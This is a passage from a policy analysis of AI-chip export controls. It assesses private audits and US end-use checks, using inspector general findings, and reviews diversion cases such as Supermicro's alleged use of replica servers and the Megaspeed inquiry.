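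Because the plan is approved in advance, auditors couldn't openly compete by promising fewer visits or smaller samples. They could still compete by doing less than the plan requires, as Gujarat's auditors did when they skipped required samples. BIS can penalize this only if it finds out, and Grunewald's summary of the proposal doesn't include re-checks, random assignment or fixed fees.

The competition that Grunewald counts on may well produce cheaper methods, but in Gujarat it pushed the average price of an audit down to about 60 percent of what the work cost. At the same ratio, a visit to the Johor site that costs $3,000 to carry out would sell for $1,800, and the auditor would have to cut $1,200 from the cost of the work. Someone would have to test whether a cheaper method still finds missing chips to know whether it is an improvement.

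Audits of exporters have a similar weakness. Carlson and Huneke, in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, cite a 2024 Senate subcommittee report on chip makers whose products had reached Russia. An audit official at one company admitted that its audits of distributors were "not difficult" and "scripted". Carlson and Huneke argue that giving every distributor the same easy audit will hardly reduce diversion if a few bad actors account for most of it. They also note that the US government has warned that private audits of forced labor in Xinjiang may not be credible. Auditors may likewise be unable to report freely in some countries that buy chips.

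Grunewald estimates that running the program would take 6 to 14 BIS employees. At the cost per employee that CNAS used, this comes to $1.8 million to $4.2 million a year. If BIS officials instead made the 840 visits a year for a million chips, at five working days per visit, BIS would need about 18 inspectors. Private auditing therefore saves few staff at that scale. It would save many more for five million chips, when direct inspection would take about 90 people.

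### Whether reputation and accreditation are enough

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that an auditor's reputation is its main asset. A firm that signs a false report may lose its accreditation and its honest clients, so it has good reason to be careful even when the client pays.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants in Gujarat had hired for themselves. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, though the sample was too small to be sure. Their clients also suffered fewer costly penalties, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for each plant's past pollution. Cleaner plants apparently paid for a trusted auditor to show the regulator that their pollution was low.

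But 15 of the 17 firms reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, and the head of the regulator said it knew which auditors were good and bad. The bad ones kept their certificates and clients. An auditor's reputation can help an honest operator prove itself, but it doesn't stop a dishonest operator from hiring another auditor.

Making audits compulsory may increase the supply of weak auditors. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found that the extra demand created by mandates came from smaller companies with little reason to buy an audit voluntarily, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff served them. In the chip trade, a large cloud company would probably hire a well-known firm even without a mandate, but the opaque start-up that worries BIS would look for the cheapest auditor on the list.

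Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with a few large auditors, but say US experience suggests it isn't reliable even in those markets without regulatory oversight. If BIS accredited only large firms, they would have more to lose, but BIS would have few replacements if it needed to revoke one's accreditation and might hesitate to do so.

### The remedies and what they cost

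The costs below are for a million chips and 840 visits a year, at $3,000 a visit unless the table gives another figure.

| Remedy | What it would fix | Rough yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Little beyond staff time | New auditors must learn the site |
| Pooled fees | Dependence on the client, and prices too low for the work | $2.5 million, which operators would pay anyway | BIS may need new legal powers to collect the money |
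| Re-checks of 20 percent of visits | Invented results and hurried visits | $500,000 | Re-checkers may collude with auditors |
| Rotation of audit firms | Habit and friendship | Some repeated preparation | The operator still chooses the next firm |
| Liability backed by a bond | Small firms with little to lose | $65,000 for a $3.3 million bond, if an insurer charges 2 percent | Fewer firms may apply |
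| Direct government inspection | Payment by the client | $5.5 million plus travel, at five working days a visit | BIS lacks the staff |

Cost is a poor reason to keep the present arrangement. A pool that covered all 840 visits would cost $2.50 a chip each year, or $25,000 for the Johor firm, which has $300 million of chips. In Gujarat, the new system cost about $1,300 a plant, and Duflo and colleagues estimated its benefits at $7,300. They warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

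Rotating auditors is probably the weakest remedy on its own. Gujarat limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a plant, and the false reports continued. Rotation is also unpopular with the companies it affects, which may be why Congress left it out of its 2002 reform of corporate auditing, although three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favor. Random assignment achieves most of what rotation does and also takes the choice of auditor away from the operator. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year where a site takes time to learn.

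India's environment ministry issued national rules in August 2025 that assign certified environmental auditors at random. The rules also ban conflicts of interest and allow the authorities to bar auditors, according to a summary by TaxTMI, an Indian legal information site. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the audits will supplement regulators' inspections, not replace them. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The rules are too new to show whether random assignment works as well nationally as it did in the trial.

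Re-checks should come first among the remedies in the table because they are cheap, they address both shilling and shirking, and BIS needs their results to decide which auditors to penalize. Random assignment and pooled fees should come next, since an auditor who fears a re-check but depends on the client still has reasons to be vague. BIS could add all three to Grunewald's proposal without changing how auditors inspect a site.

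Re-checking a fifth of 840 visits would mean 168 re-checks a year. Another private firm could do them if it could never compete for the audits, as in Gujarat. If BIS officials did them instead, the agency's roughly 1,500 annual end-use checks would rise by about 11 percent. The private auditors' honesty would then depend on how well BIS carries out and follows up its own checks. The Commerce Department's inspector general recently found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong, according to Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank.

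## How US government end-use checks have performed

BIS re-checks can keep private auditors careful only if BIS conducts its visits well and acts on what it finds. BIS completes well over a thousand end-use checks a year, and in 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general published two audits of how the agency handles them. If BIS began inspecting data centers regularly, it would start with the same staff, database and procedures.

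### From target to rating

Export compliance specialists at BIS choose what to check. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, their yearly targeting strategy gives priority to high-risk goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern, and they may pick shipments that needed no licence. Once a supervisor approves a proposed check, the specialist tries to get paperwork from the US exporter, such as the licence with its conditions, the invoice and photographs of the goods, but BIS does not require this step. Missing paperwork could be a serious problem when checking a data center, because an officer without the seller's list of serial numbers would have to rely on the operator's.

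Export control officers, who are BIS officials posted to US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits, and each covers a region. Elsewhere BIS sends a Sentinel team of two agents, who fly in and complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). At five or six checks a day, they can't stay long at any site, but checking a proper sample of the Johor firm's servers would take about five days.

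US officials generally need the host government's consent to inspect a company, and a government that objects can delay the check by not agreeing on a date. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy that gave host governments 60 days to allow a check. After that, BIS would start to put the company on its public Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive US goods without a licence. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China that had failed to schedule checks in time. The policy can punish an honest company for its government's delay, but it also gives the government a reason to cooperate, which would be a strong one for Malaysia because its data centers depend on American chips.

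On site, the officer tries to establish whether the company is genuine, whether it received the goods, and whether it has since used them up or sent them elsewhere. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a favorable, unfavorable or unverified rating, which a supervisor can confirm or change.

After an unfavorable rating, the specialist should open an investigative lead, which may become a case, and add the company to an internal watch list. BIS lacks the staff to study every license application in detail, so officials use the watch list to choose which ones to examine closely. The specialist should also add unverified companies to the watch list and can nominate them for the Unverified List.

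The watch list takes effect when a company's name appears in a licence application, so it has little effect on buyers that don't need a licence. Those buyers now include G42 and, if the exporter files its reports, American-owned sites in Johor. If an end-use check at one of them went badly, BIS would have to add the company to one of its public lists or open an investigation.

### Officers, regions and budget

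The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is more than earlier estimates of about 1,500 a year. Of these checks, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks. Export control officers made about 88 percent of the visits. BIS had 11 such officers abroad as of 2025, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a House proposal to require at least 30. Each officer therefore made an average of roughly 147 visits in the year, or about three a week, alongside other duties such as liaising with governments and companies.

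In 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed officers in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the UAE, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, plus an analyst in Canada. The officer in Singapore is just across the strait from Johor, Malaysia. Grunewald counts one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. On that count, the Singapore officer would cover Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which are four of the five countries that came under the new licence requirement in November 2026. The fifth is Brazil, and the subcommittee listed no post in Latin America. BIS officials told the subcommittee that they could check countries outside any officer's region only once every two or three years.

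Staffing has grown since then. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the agency had 12 officers overseas and wanted 30. In July 2026, BIS head Kessler said that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* treats all of them as export control officers. Some of the 25 may be funded posts that BIS has yet to fill. In the table, the agency's total budget comes from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and the other figures come from Kessler.

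| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) included the full $450 million in May. A committee bill is an early step, and Congress can still provide less, as it did for 2026, when the administration asked for $303 million and Congress provided $235 million.

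### The Senate's findings in 2024

In December 2024, the Senate subcommittee's majority staff published an investigation into why American semiconductors kept turning up in Russian weapons. They found that BIS's budget for core export control work had been roughly flat since 2010 after inflation, while its licensing workload had doubled between 2012 and 2023.

The staff also compared chip exports with the locations of BIS's end-use checks. Four large US chip makers nearly doubled their combined exports to Armenia and Georgia between 2021 and 2022, while press reports linked companies in both countries to supplying Russia. BIS made five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

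BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and some fields needed an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". An official tracing the Johor firm's subsidiaries this way could easily have missed one. BIS estimated that modernizing the systems would cost $100 million.

The staff didn't think limited funding fully excused BIS. BIS had legal power to require specific compliance measures from chip makers but relied on voluntary programs. Between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the programs of only four semiconductor-related companies.

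### The May 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus

The first of the two audits covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS's database held 2,988 checks from that period, and 676 of them mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS was already refusing licenses for high-risk goods to those two countries, so its specialists looked for goods that buyers elsewhere might send on to them. Officials rated 544 of the 676 checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS had told the Senate subcommittee that it conducted 1,304 Russia-related checks in the same two years, presumably using a broader definition.

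The auditors read the files of 157 checks, including all 132 with bad ratings and 25 favorable ones that they chose by judgement. They also interviewed the eight specialists who picked the targets.

The specialists had no common method. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. Most didn't say whether they used the targeting strategy, and one was unfamiliar with it. None had done a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. They searched millions of lines of shipping data by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

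In 111 of the 157 files, or 71 percent, the database lacked shipping records or other evidence. Specialists produced more documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked, but for seven checks they could not find any documents, not even the trip report. The 71 percent may not hold for BIS's checks in general, since the sample was heavily weighted toward checks with bad ratings. Still, one would expect files on suspicious companies to be more complete.

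The follow-up was worse. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. BIS told the auditors that it should add a company to the watch list within days of a check closing, but it did so in only 26 of the 94 unverified cases. It took more than a year in 23 cases and had not listed the company at all in 15. One company never answered the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods had supposedly gone. The export control officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

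Based on this record, if the Johor firm had refused to open its servers and been rated unverified, it would have had about a 28 percent chance of being promptly added to the watch list. Otherwise, an official reading its next licence application might have seen nothing unusual.

The auditors made six recommendations, including written procedures, training, automated targeting and having supervisors check that follow-up has happened. BIS accepted four. It rejected a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools, and the auditors accepted that reason. The two sides disagreed over the sixth, an assessment of how many high-risk shipments BIS should check. BIS replied that any such number would be arbitrary and would push staff to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual plan. The auditors have the better argument, because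 BIS can calculate a sensible number once it decides how large a loss it wants to detect and how soon.

BIS also defended its results, saying that almost 20 percent of these checks had ended in a bad rating, which it took as proof that the checks work. But most of those ratings were "unverified", and only 38 of the 676 checks, under 6 percent, turned up signs of a violation. The figures also leave out any violations that officers missed.

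A 2020 inspector general audit had already found many of the same problems, including inconsistent targeting and checks that stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data.

### The June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. About 9.3 million exports went to the two places in that period, so BIS approved roughly one verification per 14,600 exports. The ratio alone is weak evidence that BIS checked too few, because most exports are harmless.

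The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in the database. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million, less than the price of 60 AI chips at $30,000 each. The other 76 had been open for months or years, half of them for more than a year. In most of these cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the check and sent it to a supervisor. BIS gives specialists ten days to do this after a favorable result and five after an unfavorable one. Because of the delays, specialists did not open investigative leads for five checks that needed them and did not add Chinese parties from 13 checks to the watch list. BIS had the types of goods redacted from the public version of the audit, so outsiders can't tell whether any were AI chips.

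BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The database can't send reminders, and supervisors had to open each file to see how far a check had progressed. The auditors recommended that supervisors follow every check from approval to closure and report the open ones to the head of export enforcement.

BIS agreed to both recommendations but disputed the overall finding that it had not taken adequate action on China, arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement. The rise in its penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 supports that argument. But fines punish past sales and don't establish where goods exported this year are. The auditors replied that end-use checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that exported goods have not been diverted.

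Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, expects BIS to tighten its monitoring, as agencies usually do after such a report. The weak response to the 2020 audit is a reason to doubt this.

### Government visits as the backstop for data centers

Some of these problems would be smaller if the checks targeted data centers. Choosing among a few hundred large buildings with known addresses is much easier than searching millions of shipping records for a suspicious buyer. An operator that wants more chips also has good reason to respond to the embassy.

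The failures in record-keeping and follow-up would carry over to data center checks, since they occurred after the officer had left the site. The checks are also a poor fit for data centers because specialists select individual shipments, and the process the auditors describe has no scheduled return visit after a favorable rating. The Johor firm could pass a check in March and sell its servers in April. BIS would need a separate schedule of repeat visits for sites that hold chips for years.

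The record is not enough to judge how well officers notice missing chips. Neither audit team repeated visits to check the officers' findings, the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so nobody can estimate how many favorable ratings were wrong. Officers can also be deceived, as in the Supermicro case, where smugglers allegedly set up replicas for a post-shipment verification.

The auditors also did not report how many checks involved AI chips. The May audit probably covered very few such checks. Its period ended in September 2023, weeks before BIS extended its AI chip controls to more countries, so officers had little reason to count AI servers in places like the Gulf. Checking a crate of electronic parts in a warehouse gives an officer little practice for checking a hall of 1,250 running servers, and none for working out who rents them.

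### More money and better data

BIS's leaders attribute much of the shortfall to a lack of resources. Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. In February, the Commerce Department (2026) had described its enforcement resources as "spread thin", even after Congress provided more. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to approve the 2027 increase, citing the role of export controls on advanced chips. A former senior BIS agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) would rather fund end-use checks and shipment tracing than require security features on chips. He expects those features to produce many false alarms.

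More officers would improve coverage in places like Brazil. If 18 of the 40 new officers worked only on these checks, they could make the 840 visits a year that Grunewald's estimate implies for a million chips.

But both audits found much of the trouble in office work, and more visits will produce more files to process. The request does provide for this work, with 57 new positions to generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The House bill would keep $180 million available until BIS spends it, which would suit a multi-year computer project, though the committee didn't reserve the money for one.

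Other evidence suggests that management matters as much as money. GAO (2025) concluded that Commerce should improve its workforce planning and information sharing. A July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) cites press reports of dysfunction, little productivity and low morale at BIS. Some fixes are nearly free. For example, a supervisor with a weekly list of open checks could have spotted each overdue one within about a week.

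BIS could also start measuring the accuracy of its checks now by sending a second officer, at short notice, to 50 sites that recently received a favorable rating. At the present pace, this would take one officer about four months, and it would give the first estimate of how often the checks miss a problem.

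## Cases in which chips were diverted despite inspections

BIS has never measured how often its visits miss a problem, but a few criminal investigations have produced detailed accounts of how checks on AI servers can fail. The largest investigation concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The customer at the center of the alleged scheme had bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers.

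### Supermicro and its Southeast Asian customer

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names as defendants Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang arranged for a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

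Company-1 bought the $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said how much of that reached China in total, but they allege that at least $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. If a complete eight-chip server costs $400,000, that is about 1,275 servers, or 10,200 chips. At that rate, a cluster the size of the Johor firm's would have been diverted in about three weeks.

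One of Supermicro's chances to notice the alleged smuggling came in 2024. After the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as Supermicro's auditor, the board had a director review 11 export transactions that the firm had noted. The director found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls, according to *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors date part of the alleged scheme to the same year. Reviewing paperwork is weak protection against people who forge it, and Liaw sat on the board that commissioned the review.

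The company's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor, working with Company-1's executives to manage what auditors could see, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases.

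In August 2025, Supermicro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled warehouses like this one with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers. By then Company-1 was one of Supermicro's 15 largest buyers, so Supermicro, like an auditor paid by its client, had a financial interest in a clean result. Its compliance team still seems to have wanted the truth, but allegedly more senior people did not.

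### The Commerce Department's visit in December 2025

The Commerce Department conducted a post-shipment verification about seven months after the $510 million of shipments. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for the visit by moving serial-number labels onto them and packing them in Supermicro's own boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit.

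The Justice Department has not described what the officer examined. The preparations suggest that the brokers expected someone who would look at boxes and compare labels with a list. No public information indicates that the officer tried to start a machine, opened a case to look for the chips, or read the chips' built-in identifiers.

Starting a boxed AI server takes a heavy power supply and an engineer, so an officer with five other visits that week might reasonably skip it, but opening the case takes only a screwdriver. Even without access to the hardware, the officer could have called the landlords named in Company-1's leases or asked for electricity bills, since thousands of running AI servers use as much power as a small town.

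It is also unclear whether the deception worked. The Justice Department calls the staging "an attempt to pass" the inspection. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, goes further and writes that the replicas served to fool the government's audit. The officer may have believed the display or may have doubted it before arriving. Arrests came only three months later, and surveillance cameras had recorded the brokers at work. Officials have not explained what first led them to Company-1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the visit helped the investigation or nearly derailed it.

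Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives March 2027 for Liaw's trial, though it is the only source for that date. Supermicro is not a defendant. It says that the accused deceived it and that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

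Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers went to China. It is much weaker evidence about the roles of Liaw and Chang, and the account of the two inspections still comes mainly from the indictment.

### Megaspeed and the boxes Nvidia could not open

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, keeps chips in working data centers, so it looks more like the operators that BIS wrote its security conditions for. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* traces Megaspeed to a Chinese games company and describes it as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It has reportedly bought more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

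Prosecutors have not publicly charged Megaspeed or anyone who works there. The company says that it cooperated with US inspections and takes export law seriously.

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

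The statement doesn't give the result of the June check. Since Singaporean officers took part, it probably happened in Singapore, whereas the data centers that Nvidia's staff visited were in Malaysia. Inspectors can use an interview at a head office to test whether a company is genuine, but they can't count racks in another country from there.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, looked at racks and found no evidence of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), he testified that Nvidia's general counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes.

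The visitors found no evidence, but that means little because they could not open the containers most likely to hold it. By BIS's standards, Nvidia's visit arguably deserved an "unverified" rating. Stopping sales was the right response to the refusal, but in November 2025 Nvidia was still telling Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.

Reporters then found gaps that the visits had not. Much of what follows comes from Bloomberg, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays it:

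- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and the count was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-center operators. Two of the eight said they held no Megaspeed hardware.
- Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that Megaspeed imported in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales.

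The 50,000 chips are more than a third of those Megaspeed reportedly bought. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia's account could be true, because operators do store servers while they wait for power or space. Its inspectors could also have been misled as Supermicro's auditors were, which they could not have detected by only counting boxes.

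The imports after the ban have several possible explanations. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through server makers and distributors, so its refusal to sell may not stop a partner that already has stock. Some of the goods may have left the factory before June. Commerce has also let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacements since then, though 17,544 chips would be an unusually large number of replacements.

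### What remains in dispute over Megaspeed

Nvidia has given more than one reason for cutting Megaspeed off. Jensen Huang cited the boxes in his Senate testimony. Some months earlier, Nvidia's general counsel had reportedly told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang. When House members questioned Jensen Huang two days before the Senate hearing, he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to a summary by the committee's Republican majority that *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) cites.

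Whether the inspection worked depends on which version is right. If the seller acted because of the refusal to open boxes, the inspection gave it an effective warning. If it acted because of the letter Commerce had sent a month earlier requesting records, the visits did little.

Washington's handling of the case is also contested. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to sell to a particular customer. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times account in which the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed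 export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026), which adds that most of the account comes from unnamed officials.

The central question is whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes a late November 2026 Bloomberg report of restricted Nvidia chips at a Chinese data center linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300 chips back to the server maker Gigabyte. Jensen Huang told senators he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as now saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He was speaking about Nvidia's chips in general and has not said that Megaspeed's were among those smuggled.

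Nvidia was a poor choice of inspector because it had sold billions of dollars of hardware, through its partners, to the company it was checking. A finding of diversion would have raised awkward questions about those sales.

In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The case has lacked a full count from the start, but this one comes 17 months after the BIS visit, and the company under suspicion is paying for it. The Gujarat trial is a good reason to have someone else recount a sample of the chips.

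US officials became suspicious of Megaspeed when they noticed that it was importing far more chips than its declared data centers could hold. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 136,000 chips need roughly 200 megawatts. A power connection of that size is much harder to fake than a label, and the grid company keeps its own records. BIS could ask every large buyer for proof of available power before a shipment leaves, confirm it with the utility, and limit how long servers may stay in their boxes.

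### Cases that a tip or a paper trail exposed

By contrast, inspections seem to have played no part in uncovering Singapore's fraud case over servers with Nvidia chips, which became public in early 2025. Officials opened the investigation after an anonymous tip-off. The minister in charge, K. Shanmugam, said the investigation was independent of US export controls and no foreign government had requested it, according to Fortune (2025).

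According to the same article, Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had the servers they had bought. The request became public in December 2024. According to the indictment, a Supermicro co-founder was by then already helping a Southeast Asian customer send servers to China.

Other prosecutions involve no data center. In late 2025, the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper shut down a network that had allegedly moved tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100 and H200 chips to China using false documents and new labels. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. Neither scheme needed a warehouse that could pass an inspection,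 because the chips were supposedly in transit to another destination.

| | Supermicro's customer | Megaspeed | Singapore fraud case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of site | Rented warehouses | Data centers in Malaysia, with some servers in boxes | None made public |
| Who inspected | Supermicro, then Commerce | Nvidia; BIS with Singaporean officers | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Notice given | Enough to prepare the site | Not made public | Not applicable |
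| Method of check | Visits to stored servers; tests not made public | Nvidia's site visits and inventory checks; BIS's visit and interview | None before the tip-off |
| Outcome | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one absent | Nvidia reported no diversion; no public charges | Fraud investigation |
| What revealed the problem | Not made public | Imports too large for the declared sites | Anonymous tip |

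The row on notice has the least information and would be one of the most useful to fill in. In the Supermicro case, the brokers had time to unpack, relabel and repack replicas before the officer arrived. If the officer had arrived the same morning the brokers were notified, the warehouse might have been empty.

### Estimates of total smuggling

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate is a judgement based on scattered public evidence.

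In the criminal cases, the servers allegedly diverted during three weeks of spring 2025 held about as many chips as CNAS's lowest estimate for all of 2024. Unless smuggling grew enormously between the two years, that estimate looks too low.

Adding up prosecutions gives a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Besides the $510 million in the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged a Californian man in the autumn of 2026 with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. At $400,000 a server, the two cases involve about 16,000 chips, or 56,000 if everything that Company-1 bought also went to China. If smuggling matched CNAS's middle estimate in both 2024 and 2025, 280,000 chips got through. These two cases, the largest that prosecutors have brought, would then account for 6 to 20 percent of them.

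*How to Catch a GPU* expects about a million chips to remain untraced, but that figure is also a poor estimate of how many were smuggled. It is far too high because it covers all years and includes chips whose honest owners don't publish what they have. It can also leave out smuggled chips. A tracer working from sales records would list Company-1's servers under Company-1 and count them as explained while they were running in China.

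None of these methods can distinguish chips that left a working data center from chips that never reached one, and security conditions on operators would affect only the first kind.

### Selection by discovery

These cases cannot be used to calculate a meaningful failure rate for inspections. Each became public because a camera, a tip or an import record exposed the people involved. Visits that found all the chips in place did not make the news, and neither did thefts that nobody has noticed. The four known checks in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases produced no public report of a missing chip, but the number of similar visits that correctly found no chips missing is unknown.

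Large schemes are also more likely to be discovered. Megaspeed stood out because its purchases ran to billions of dollars. If the Johor firm sold 200 out of 10,000 chips and wrote them off as broken, its imports would still match its power supply, and journalists would have no reason to contact its landlord.

Most known cases involve resellers, brokers and warehouses, and none of the accused companies is known to have accepted anything like the conditions in Supplement No. 10. At the time, Megaspeed's purchases for Malaysia needed a licence only if it had a Chinese parent, and US investigators are looking at its alleged Chinese ownership, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The cases are therefore poor evidence about operators such as Microsoft, which have more to lose and whose buildings are full of running machines that inspectors could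 test.

The accusation most relevant to periodic audits is against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and it is among the least documented. According to Tom's Hardware, the company is accused of setting up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia, letting auditors visit them, and then having the chips shipped onward. The same article mentions schemes in which people removed chips from servers after an inspection. Even an inspector who tested every machine would miss such a scheme, because the chips would still be in place during the inspection.

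## Detecting unauthorized use of chips that stay in place

An inspector can confirm that every chip is present and running without learning who is using it. According to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. The rental broke no export rule at the time.

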